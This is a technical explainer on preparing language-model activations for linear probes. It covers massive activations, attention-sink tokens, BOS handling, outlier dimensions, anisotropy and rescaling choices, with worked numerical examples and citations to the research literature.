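# Normalizing activations for linear probes: outlier dimensions, attention-sink tokens and whitening

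## Linear probes and the uneven scale of hidden activations

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network, which is kept frozen, to find out what information those activations hold. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a word is plural, then they contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and language researchers have since applied them to many models and properties.

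In a language model, a few tokens and dimensions can have activations hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. An average, probe or similarity score that uses the raw activations may reflect little besides those few values. Many researchers therefore drop some tokens, or center, rescale or whiten the activations, before they fit a probe. They disagree on the method, and the choice can change the result.

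### From text to activation vectors

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many tokenizers (the programs that do the cutting) also put a beginning-of-sequence marker, the BOS token, in front of the text. The model swaps each token for a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer has an attention block, which gathers information from the current token and the ones before it, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token alone. Both blocks add their output to the list they started from. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the update for one token, which in words is

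new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is that token's activation vector (called a "hidden state" in many papers), and each position in the vector is a dimension.

Adding each block's output to the residual stream does nothing to keep the values small. Most modern models normalize the copy of the stream that each block takes as input, not the stream itself. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The block therefore receives a normalized vector, while a researcher who records the residual stream gets the unnormalized one. *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (2026) points out that the residual stream in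 these models has no upper bound on its size.

The usual measure of that size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the mean norm grew over five sampled layers by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Layer for layer, it was 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama. The appendix of *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents that the widely used HuggingFace library returns raw vectors for every layer of Qwen2 and Llama models except the last, which it returns after the final normalization. A jump at the last layer of a layer-by-layer plot may therefore come only from that normalization.

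### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the activation vectors at one layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the labels from the vectors. The common choice is logistic regression. It holds one weight per dimension, in a vector w, plus a constant b, and turns an activation vector x into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

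The dot product w·x multiplies each entry of x by its weight and adds up the products. With w = (2, −1), b = 0.5 and x = (1, 1), the score is 1.5 and the probability about 0.82. Training looks for the w and b that minimize

average of −log(probability of the correct label) + λ‖w‖².

The second term is the L2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared norm of the weights, and λ sets its strength. (The scikit-learn library uses a parameter C instead, and a larger C means a weaker penalty.) With thousands of dimensions and perhaps a few hundred examples, a probe without a penalty can fit its training labels by chance. The same λ applies to every weight regardless of the scale of its dimension, which is one reason that scale matters. A difference-of-means probe takes less compute because it needs no fitting. Its direction is the mean activation of one class minus that of the other, and its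 score is the dot product of an activation with that direction.

Often the label belongs to a whole text rather than a single token, so the researcher has to pool, or combine many tokens into one vector or one score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the formula for the simplest case, the average of w·x over all tokens. For a plain linear probe, this equals the score of the averaged vector, so one token with an enormous vector moves the result whichever is computed.

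Linear probes are commonly scored by held-out accuracy or AUROC. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct labels on examples not used in training. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If the positives score 3 and 1 and the negatives 2 and 0, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cutoff between the classes.

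Splitting data into training and held-out sets takes some care. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), each question appears in two versions, and both always go into the same half of the split, because otherwise the probe could exploit the shared wording. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as the model, and that a property a probe can find may play no part in the model's own predictions. One control is to give each word a random label, train the same probe again, and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, did this on 25 models. Their probes identified a word's dictionary form with accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers, but the difference from the control was close to zero. For grammatical endings,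 the difference was 0.4 to 0.6.

Papers differ on whether to rescale activations before training probes. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) standardizes them, while *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) uses raw residual-stream vectors with no centering or scaling. Both set C = 1, but the penalty has a different effect in each because the activations are scaled differently.

### Describing a cloud of vectors

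Three tokens in a model with only two dimensions might have activation vectors (8, −1), (10, 0) and (12, 1). Their mean, the average in each dimension, is (10, 0). The variance of a dimension is the average squared difference from its mean, about 2.67 for the first dimension and 0.67 for the second. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 1.63 and 0.82. Covariance measures whether two dimensions move together. It is the average, over the tokens, of the product of the two differences from the mean, here 1.33. The positive sign means a token high in one dimension tends to be high in the other. A covariance matrix is the table of all these variances and covariances.

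The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the cloud varies most. These points all lie on one line, so PC1 points along (2, 1) and accounts for all the variance. In a real model, the variance is spread across thousands of components, often very unequally.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their norms, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Two tokens with activations (8, −1) and (12, 1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they look almost identical. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), gives (−2, −1) and (2, 1), whose cosine is −1, even though the difference between the tokens is unchanged. The 0.98 came almost entirely from the 10 they share in the first coordinate.

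### Extreme tokens, outlier dimensions and anisotropy

Extreme tokens are rare tokens whose hidden states contain a few very large values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, called these values massive activations and loosely defined them as having a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. In Llama-2-7B they found at most four such values among some 40,000, always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. These tokens also act as attention sinks, meaning that they receive a large share of attention whatever their content. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found that 20 of 24 newer checkpoints meet the same criteria, with maxima from around a hundred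 to about 700,000. In Llama-3.2-3B, the BOS token's vector has a norm of about 593, some 14 times that of other tokens, and *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that this vector did not vary at all across eight prompts. A vector that never varies gives a probe no information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes massive activations to the normalization and feed-forward weights of one layer.

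Outlier dimensions have a far larger mean or variance over ordinary tokens than other dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called them rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 model, they found one dimension with a mean of 180, while the other 767 averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, counted the dimensions whose values are among the most extreme 1% on at least half of all inputs. They found between 4 and 38, out of several thousand, in the last layer of each of eight more recent models. In theory no dimension should be special, but some are, and Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the usual training optimizer.

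The evidence favours treating massive activations and outlier dimensions as distinct, although the literature often conflates them, partly because massive activations also occur in fixed dimensions. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026), for instance, locates massive activations in a small subset of "feature dimensions or tokens". Sun and colleagues searched Llama-2-7B and 13B for outlier dimensions using an older criterion and found 10 and 25 respectively, none of which was a massive-activation dimension. Macocco and colleagues add that massive activations appear mostly in middle layers and at particular tokens, whereas the outlier dimensions they studied are in the last layer and appear for most inputs. The distinction matters in practice because leaving out the first token removes most massive activations in many models but does not fix a dimension that is large at every token.

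A careless sample can make an attention-sink token look like an outlier dimension. Suppose a dimension is near zero for 99 ordinary tokens and 2,000 for the first token. Its mean is then 20 and its standard deviation about 199, so a per-dimension statistic will flag it. This may explain a contrast in Li and Subramani, who attribute a collapse in the number of principal components to "outlier dimensions" and cite maxima of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. They sampled only the words of a sentence. Llama's tokenizer puts a BOS token first, so the sample excludes the sink, while in Qwen the sink is the sentence's own first token, which the sample includes. This is a guess, but it would explain the gap without any great difference between the models.

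Anisotropy is the uneven spread of activation vectors over directions. It is usually measured by the average cosine similarity of random token pairs, which would be near zero for an even spread. In layer 11 of XLNet it was 0.98, and Timkey and van Schijndel traced 99.6% of that to a single dimension. Outlier dimensions can therefore cause anisotropy, but any large mean that the vectors share also causes it, as the three-token cloud above shows. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the shared mean directly, as the norm of the mean vector divided by the mean of the vectors' norms. This ratio is 0.997 for the three tokens, close to the maximum of 1. Anisotropy persists in current models, and *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models.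 Whether anisotropy is merely an artifact is open to dispute, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that the syntax of language favours such a geometry.

### How a score can move while the model stays the same

An invertible rescaling of the activations would not affect a linear probe trained with unlimited data and no penalty, because the fitted weights could undo it. Real probes have limited data, a penalty and often an averaging step. An average that includes the BOS token contains that token's constant vector divided by the number of tokens, so it varies with text length. This improves the probe's performance if one class has longer texts, and can obscure the signal if length varies for unrelated reasons. A penalized probe on raw activations tends to rely on outlier dimensions, because small weights there have a large effect on its output. Timkey and van Schijndel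 found that such dimensions track punctuation and position, so performance can rise when the classes differ in punctuation and fall when they do not. A large mean vector, which usually accompanies anisotropy, adds a constant to every probe output, so a cutoff chosen on one dataset can fail on another with a different mean. If the classes come from different sources, the probe may separate them by their means alone.

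The size of the effect varies widely. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), a similarity measure for Llama-3.1-8B fell 24% short of its reference level when the average included the BOS token and 41% short when it didn't. By contrast, *Representation of syntax in LLMs* reports nearly the same best scores for raw (0.7755) and layer-normalized (0.7741) GPT-2 activations, using structural probes, which recover a sentence's grammatical tree from distances between word vectors.

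### The order of work

The steps depend on one another, and most of the avoidable errors come from taking them out of order.

1. Inspect the activations at the layer in question: the norm of each token, and the mean and variance of each dimension. A result from another model, or another layer, is no substitute.
2. Select the tokens that will enter the probe or the average. This has to precede any rescaling, because a single BOS token in the sample can inflate a standard deviation a hundredfold.
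3. Rescale, if at all. Centering subtracts the mean vector of a reference set. Standardization also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. Whitening is a linear transform that gives every direction unit variance and removes the correlations between dimensions. Some researchers instead delete a few dominant dimensions or principal components.
4. Fit the probe, with the means and standard deviations taken from the training examples only and then applied unchanged to the test examples, as in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*.
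5. Compare layers, models or classes, by probe score or by a similarity measure, after the same treatment on both sides.
6. Check the result by repeating the analysis with other defensible choices at steps 2 and 3. A finding that appears under only one of them may belong to the preprocessing.

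## Finding the tokens with extreme activations

Extreme tokens are easy to spot, and it helps to look for them first because they distort every later statistic. You can run a few dozen texts through the model, record the residual stream after every layer, and plot the norm of each token's activation vector by token position and layer. In most models, the first position has a far larger norm than the rest from a few layers in until shortly before the final layer. You can then flag every token whose norm exceeds a chosen multiple of the median norm at that layer, and list the largest coordinates of each flagged token to check whether the same few dimensions recur.

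A token's norm should be compared with the median norm because the extreme token inflates the mean. There is no agreed multiple of the median above which a token counts as extreme. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium is close to ten times that of other tokens. The ratio is about fourteen in Llama-3.2-3B, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of a hundred or more in Llama 3 8B. A cutoff of five would catch the extreme token in all three models, while a cutoff of ten might miss it in GPT-2. Papers should state the cutoff they use.

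Fixed cutoffs on single coordinates don't transfer well between models. The usual definition of a massive activation requires a value of at least 100, so it fails on small models, which show the same pattern at lower values, as McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) point out in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. They instead use the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median coordinate at the sink token, in the layer where that ratio peaks. During training, this ratio can rise while the largest coordinate falls, because the median falls faster, so it is safer to report the largest coordinate as well.

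The sink dimensions differ between models, and even between training runs of the same model. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. The three largest sink dimensions were 357, 130 and 966 in the first copy, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third.

Position alone is not a reliable way to find the tokens with extreme activations. The layer where the extremes begin and the position of the attention sink varied with the seed, and the sink was not always the first token. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found massive activations on ordinary words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. In GPT-2, Baroni and colleagues excluded end-of-text markers as well as the first position because both have unusually high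 variance. Training and evaluation sequences often contain several documents joined by such markers, so dropping only position 0 would miss some of these markers.

The largest activations can also overflow the 16-bit float16 format. In some Gemma-3 models they exceed 65,536, which is beyond the format's range, so they become infinities when stored in it. Owen and colleagues had to run all their Gemma-3 models in 32-bit precision.

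### How the extreme values arise

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process through Llama and Qwen models, where it begins with what attention does to the first token. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It scores each available token by the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head returns the weighted sum of the values. Under causal masking, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's weight on itself is 1 whatever its content. Attention therefore multiplies the first token's vector by a fixed matrix, the same for every text. In the early layers, that matrix turns the vector of almost any first token toward one particular direction, s.

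An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along s. In Llama-style models this block computes two linear functions of its input, passes one of them through a nonlinearity called SiLU, and multiplies the results entry by entry. For the tokens in question SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so the output is a product of two linear functions, which is quadratic. For an extreme dimension k it comes to roughly

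output in dimension k ≈ λₖ (s·x̃)²,

where x̃ is the normalized input and λₖ is a gain. The gain is very large for only a handful of dimensions, and those dimensions share nearly the same s. Normalization fixes the norm of x̃ at √d, where d is the number of dimensions, so (s·x̃)² equals d times the squared cosine between s and x̃. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions. An input with a cosine of 1/64 to s, typical of an unrelated direction, gives an output of about λₖ, while one with a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024 λₖ. This explains why only a few tokens spike, why they spike in only a few dimensions, and why those dimensions rise together in nearly fixed proportions.

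Sun, Canziani and colleagues place the jump in the feed-forward block of the second layer in Llama 2 7B and of the seventh in Qwen3 8B. For Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* identifies one layer, layer 7. In that layer, the learned scale of the normalization step before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors, and the feed-forward weights then account for most of the amplification.

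Periods and newlines develop extreme activations in a similar way. Their embeddings, the vectors that the model starts from, align with the learned scales of the first normalization steps, so they are unusually large after normalization. Many early heads then put most of a delimiter's attention on the delimiter itself. This makes it much like a first token, and the same fixed matrices map it toward s.

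Once the extreme values are in the residual stream, they persist through many blocks because what later blocks add in those dimensions is two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel them by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second-to-last layer. A plot of the last layer alone may therefore not show the extreme values.

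Between those two points, every block receives a normalized copy of the extreme vector, in which the small entries have shrunk to nearly zero. Take a vector of 4,096 entries in which two are 2,000 and 1,000 and the rest have size 0.2. Its norm is about 2,236. Rescaling it to norm 64 reduces the large entries to 57.2 and 28.6 and the others to about 0.006, whereas the entries of an ordinary normalized vector have a typical size of 1. A second token with the same two large values but different small ones would be almost identical after normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 among the extreme tokens of Llama 2 7B after the jump, although the vectors had differed before it.

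This near-constant vector causes attention sinks. A head computes its keys from the normalized vectors, so the extreme tokens all get almost the same key, confined to one or two dimensions. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so those heads give the extreme token the highest attention score on nearly every input. In Qwen3-4B, the sinks begin in the layer right after the jump.

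Extreme activations often arise through a single feed-forward block, but not in every model. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues attribute the largest growth of the first token's norm to attention in layer 3, and in Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B the norm grows in more than one stage. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with altered feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard design, 688 when each block was a single linear layer, and 637 when attention layers replaced the feed-forward blocks. Nonlinear feed-forward blocks make the growth abrupt and large, but extreme values also appear without them.

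### Why a BOS token holds no label information

The BOS token is the same in every text, so every text enters the first layer with the same vector at position 0. Attention at that position uses only that vector, so its output is the same for every text. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, so its output is the same too. The second layer then starts with the same vector at position 0, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the BOS vector at any given layer depends only on the model.

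A probe trained on that vector gives every text the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A result above chance suggests a mistake, such as a wrong token index or padding that has shifted the positions. The same is true of any fixed opening, such as a system message that begins every prompt, because the vectors of its tokens are also identical across prompts. It is not true of encoder models such as BERT, whose first token attends to the whole text.

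A delimiter such as a period in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so the small entries of its raw vector may well differ with the context, but its massive values hardly vary. Owen and colleagues overwrote the massive values at the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity, a score for next-word prediction in which lower is better. When they set the values to zero in Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.26 to about 18,441. When they replaced them with average values from a different dataset, using one average for first tokens and one for the others, perplexity stayed at 7.26. The model therefore depends heavily on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

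### Models that add no BOS token

Qwen tokenizers add no BOS token, so position 0 holds the first word or word piece of the text, but it still spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary token at position 0 in seven Llama and Qwen models and counted those that developed massive activations. In Qwen2.5 7B 98.4% did, and in Qwen3 8B 99.93% did. The share was just as high in the Llama models, which do have a BOS token. The same tokens rarely spiked at later positions. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their random initial values.

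This fits the guess that Li and Subramani's large maxima in Qwen2.5-1.5B came from the first word of each sentence.

Without a BOS token, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so texts that start with the same token have identical vectors at that position in every layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* shows, with inputs from several tasks, that in Qwen3-4B even different first tokens have vectors with cosine similarity close to 1 after layer 7. A probe on these vectors could learn at most something about the first token, and it would have trouble doing so from raw activations because the token's identity probably survives in the small coordinates.

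Gemma behaves differently. Owen and colleagues ran each model with and without its BOS token. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only with the token. The Gemma-3 models had them either way, but they were much smaller without it. Perplexity was worse without the token in all the Gemma models. A paper should therefore report whether the BOS token was included, since this tokenizer setting can determine whether a Gemma sample contains extreme tokens. To remove the extremes, it is better to keep the BOS token in the input and drop its vector from the sample, because the model handles the text worse without the token.

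The same setting affects published comparisons. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran their original analyses of massive activations without a BOS token by default and confirmed the result with a BOS token in only three models.

### How much models differ

The size and importance of massive activations vary widely, even within a model family. When Owen and colleagues set them to zero, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.05 to 101.73 in Gemma-2-2B but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-7B it reached 2.76 × 10²⁴. Falcon-2-11B's perplexity barely changed, from 4.91 to 5.28, and OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues could not find an indicator that reliably separates models that depend on these activations from those that do not.

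Normalization has a large effect on the first token's norm. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models by replacing its division by each vector's standard deviation with division by a fixed number. They did this one normalization step at a time, with fine-tuning in between, then measured norms on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. In the GPT-2 Medium models with LayerNorm, the first token's norm rose from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to other tokens. The training objective also penalized differences in scale between positions, which could have produced this result by itself, but they saw the same change in runs without the penalty.

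The attention sinks mostly remained in the model without LayerNorm. The sink rate, the share of heads in which the first token receives at least 30% of the attention, was 45.3% in that model and 55.3% in the original. A researcher who used only attention weights to find extreme tokens would flag the first token in both models, although its norm is extreme in only one.

Gated attention reduces both massive activations and attention to the first token. The model multiplies the output of attention by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector, which lets it switch off a head. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained two models with the Pythia-410M architecture, one with the gate and one without. Their measure of massive activations was 320.0 in the ungated model and 67.4 in the gated one, and the first token's average share of attention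 fell from 0.084 to 0.013. They also trained linear probes at each layer to predict the next token, and the probes reached comparable loss on both models, even without the first position. This is some evidence that extreme activations can be reduced without much change in what a probe can read from the other tokens, at least in a small model and for this target. Some production models, including Qwen3-Next, have begun to use the gate.

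In hybrid models, the extreme activations rise and fall with depth. These models save computation by replacing most attention layers with linear attention, which summarizes the earlier tokens in a running state of fixed size, and keep only an occasional full attention layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied five kinds of linear attention. In models with one full attention layer in twelve, the sink token's largest activation within each block of linear layers fell immediately before the full attention layer in 99.4% to 100% of cases. Between these spikes, the activation dropped sharply. In one 1.3-billion-parameter family, the layers in between kept on average 18.4% of the spike's height with one full attention layer in twelve and 77.8% with one in three. The pattern recurred in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion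 parameters, including versions of Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H. The spikes were smaller in the Qwen3.5 models, which use gated full attention.

Activations from two neighbouring layers of a hybrid model may therefore need different treatment before probing, and a check at one layer is weak evidence about the next. Ranking tokens by activation size can also mislead here, because the largest token changes from layer to layer, so a plot of the maximum mixes different tokens. Su and colleagues instead pick the token that receives the most attention from later tokens on average, then follow that token's largest coordinate through the layers.

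### Growth during training

Extreme activations appear early in training. In Pythia-410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's large norm and the attention sinks appear around step 1,000 of 143,000. McClendon and colleagues found that the three dimensions that end up largest already held the top three ranks by about step 4,000 and kept them. Their distance from the other dimensions grew later. With dimensions ranked by size, the largest ratio between neighbours rose from near 1 to about 17 by the end of training. Checkpoints from the middle of a run may therefore show a gradual slope where the final model has a clear break, and a rule tuned on the final model may flag nothing, or too much, in earlier checkpoints.

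The size of extreme activations depends on the training recipe, especially on weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. When McClendon and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint near the peak in activation size, the typical activation shrank with weight decay, even at a constant learning rate, but kept growing without it. Across runs with different decay strengths λ, the peak of the largest activation scaled roughly as 1/√λ, so four times the decay would roughly halve it. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, switching weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while attention sinks became less common.

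To explain why training favours such large values, McClendon and colleagues build on an account by Chen and Yao (2026) based on gradients, the signals by which training adjusts the weights. Many later tokens attend to a sink, so their gradients accumulate there. Normalization divides the gradient passing back through it by the size of the token's vector, so a huge vector keeps the accumulated gradient small. In their ablations, the product of gradient size and vector size stayed roughly constant, as the account predicts. But the account gives only a lower bound on the vector's size, and McClendon and colleagues attribute the end of its growth to weight decay.

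### Why attention sinks form

The mechanism above explains how a sink can form, but not why training should produce one. One possible explanation is that softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. The first token is the natural place because every later token can attend to it. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2024) brought the phenomenon to wide notice and applied it by keeping the sink tokens in memory while a model processes a long stream of text.

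The best evidence for the softmax account comes from experiments that give models another way to switch a head off. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of one 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each and recorded each variant's largest activation and its sink ratio, which is closely related to the sink rate.

| Variant | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
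| Standard model | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Normalization replaced by an entry-by-entry squashing function | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate computed from the current vector, one per channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Fixed gate, one per channel | 1,922 | 42.2% | 10.1 |
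| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

A gate that responds to the current token nearly eliminates sinks, while a fixed gate hardly reduces them, as one would expect if the sink were a substitute for a missing off switch. Owen and colleagues found further evidence by retraining GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head, to which any token can attend. A large share of the attention went to this artificial slot. But in a Llama-style model with one billion parameters, the slot attracted attention only in a few early layers, after which the BOS token became the sink again.

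Another explanation is that sinks guard against over-mixing, an idea that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues and McClendon and colleagues both attribute to Barbero and colleagues (2025). Each attention layer blends information from other tokens into each vector, so after many layers the vectors could become too alike. A head that attends to the first token blends in very little, because that token's value vector is close to zero. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that attention spreads widely over the tokens in early layers and narrows sharply once the first token's norm jumps. In Pythia-410M, the strength of the sinks in the middle layers also varied with the prompt, while the early mixing did not, so the sinks look more like a way of regulating mixing than a fixed quirk of the model.

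The last row of the table doesn't fit the over-mixing account well. If sinks protect against mixing over long contexts, training on long contexts should produce more of them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the opposite. When the training loss covered only distant positions, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, and to 1.2% in one variant. They conclude that sinks mainly let a head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. This result comes from one architecture, and it doesn't rule out a weaker version of the over-mixing account, in which sinks limit unhelpful mixing of any kind. That version is largely compatible with the softmax account. Softmax would explain why a head needs somewhere to put unused weight, and over-mixing would explain why the head is often better off not using that weight.

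Sinks may also be a consequence of representations collapsing into a few directions, though this explanation has the weakest evidence. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations come first and produce both the sinks and the apparent collapse. When they deleted the feed-forward block's contribution to the BOS token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B, the first token stayed within twice the norm of the others, the sink rate fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero, and the collapse did not occur. In Pythia-410M, however, the same kind of deletion prevented the collapse but left the sinks in place, so in that model the sinks cannot be a result of the collapse. Similarly, the variant with the squashing function in the table has small activations but the highest sink ratio, so its sinks cannot be a result of massive activations.

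### Why one huge token makes a matrix look nearly rank one

The "collapse" in these experiments is a property of the activation matrix, which has one row per token and one column per dimension. Its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, with σ₁ the largest. If σ₁ accounts for nearly all of their total, the matrix is nearly rank one, meaning every row is close to a multiple of one vector. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the spread over directions falls sharply in the middle layers of many models, which they call a compression valley. They prove that a single row with a very large norm is enough to cause one.

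The proof takes a few lines. Let x₀ be the huge row and x₁, x₂, … the others. Write M for the squared norm of x₀ and R for the sum of the squared norms of the others. The squares of all the singular values add up to M + R. The largest of these squares, σ₁², is the greatest value that the sum of (xᵢ·v)² over all rows can take for any vector v of norm 1. Any particular choice of v therefore gives a lower bound, so choose the direction of x₀ itself. The huge row contributes M. Each other row contributes its squared norm times the squared cosine of its angle with x₀. If α is the average of those squared cosines, weighted by squared norm, then

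σ₁² ≥ M + αR, and the share of σ₁² in the total is at least (M + αR) / (M + R).

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the BOS token has 100 times the norm of the others, and the other vectors are perpendicular to it, so that α = 0. In units of an ordinary token's squared norm, M is 10,000 and R is 99, so the share is at least 99%. If the BOS token's norm is only 14 times as large, as in Llama-3.2-3B, the bound is 66%. With 1,000 tokens the two bounds fall to 91% and 16%, so the apparent collapse depends on text length as well as the model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked the bound on 100 texts in Pythia-410M and found that the measured values nearly matched it in the layers where the first token's norm is huge.

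The bound holds even if the ordinary tokens are spread evenly over every direction available to them, so a valley measured with the BOS token included doesn't prove that the other tokens have become less varied. Deleting the flagged rows and recomputing the singular values shows whether they have. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do interpret the valley as a real phase of the model's computation. Centering can't replace deleting the rows, because subtracting the mean removes only about 1/T of the huge row, where T is the number of tokens, and that row can still determine the direction of PC1.

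## Finding outlier dimensions

With the extreme tokens masked, you can look for dimensions that are large on ordinary text by recording the activation vectors of a few thousand tokens at one layer and computing four numbers for each dimension: the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square (RMS, √(mean² + standard deviation²)) and the kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when rare extreme values cause much of the spread.

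The four numbers help identify different problems. A dimension with a large mean and a small standard deviation is a nearly constant offset, which gives a probe little information but inflates every norm and cosine similarity. A dimension with a large standard deviation can dominate a penalized probe. High kurtosis usually means that the mask has missed an extreme token. A dimension that is 0 for 99 tokens and 2,000 for one has a kurtosis of about 98, and the kurtosis would be the same if the spike were 20. Ranking the dimensions by RMS catches both large means and large spreads, while ranking by variance alone misses the constant offsets.

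He, Noci and colleagues use a single number for a whole layer in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024). With sⱼ as the RMS of dimension j, it is

K = average of sⱼ⁴ / (average of sⱼ²)².

K is 1 when all dimensions have the same RMS and approaches the number of dimensions when one has a much larger RMS than the rest. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, all with RMS 1 except one, K is about 589 if the outlier has RMS 50 but only 3.3 if it has RMS 10. K is useful for tracking severe outliers through training, but a dimension ten times larger than the others is easier to spot in the ranked list.

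### What changes if the extreme tokens stay in

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, recorded activations from Qwen3-235B. The first token exceeded 1,000 in dimensions 1806 and 1423, but most other tokens were large only in 1423. Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The first has a value of 1,000 in both dimensions, and the others have 1 in dimension 1806 and 10 in 1423. The RMS values over all 100 tokens are nearly equal, at 100.0 and 100.5, but without the first token they are 1 and 10. The median absolute value hardly changes when the first token is removed, so it makes a good second column in the ranking.

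Steady outliers also occur in models with no spikes to mask. Qiu and colleagues found one in dimension 1572 of Qwen3-Next, whose largest activation anywhere was only 38.5, and others in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has no massive activations.

The opposite mistake is to treat every token with a large value in a known sink dimension as extreme. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that two prominent sink dimensions of Qwen2.5-Omni, 458 and 2570, are large across a wide range of tokens. A sink rule taken from work on vision-language models therefore flagged a substantial fraction of all tokens, including image tokens that carried meaning, so a mask built with that rule would remove useful data.

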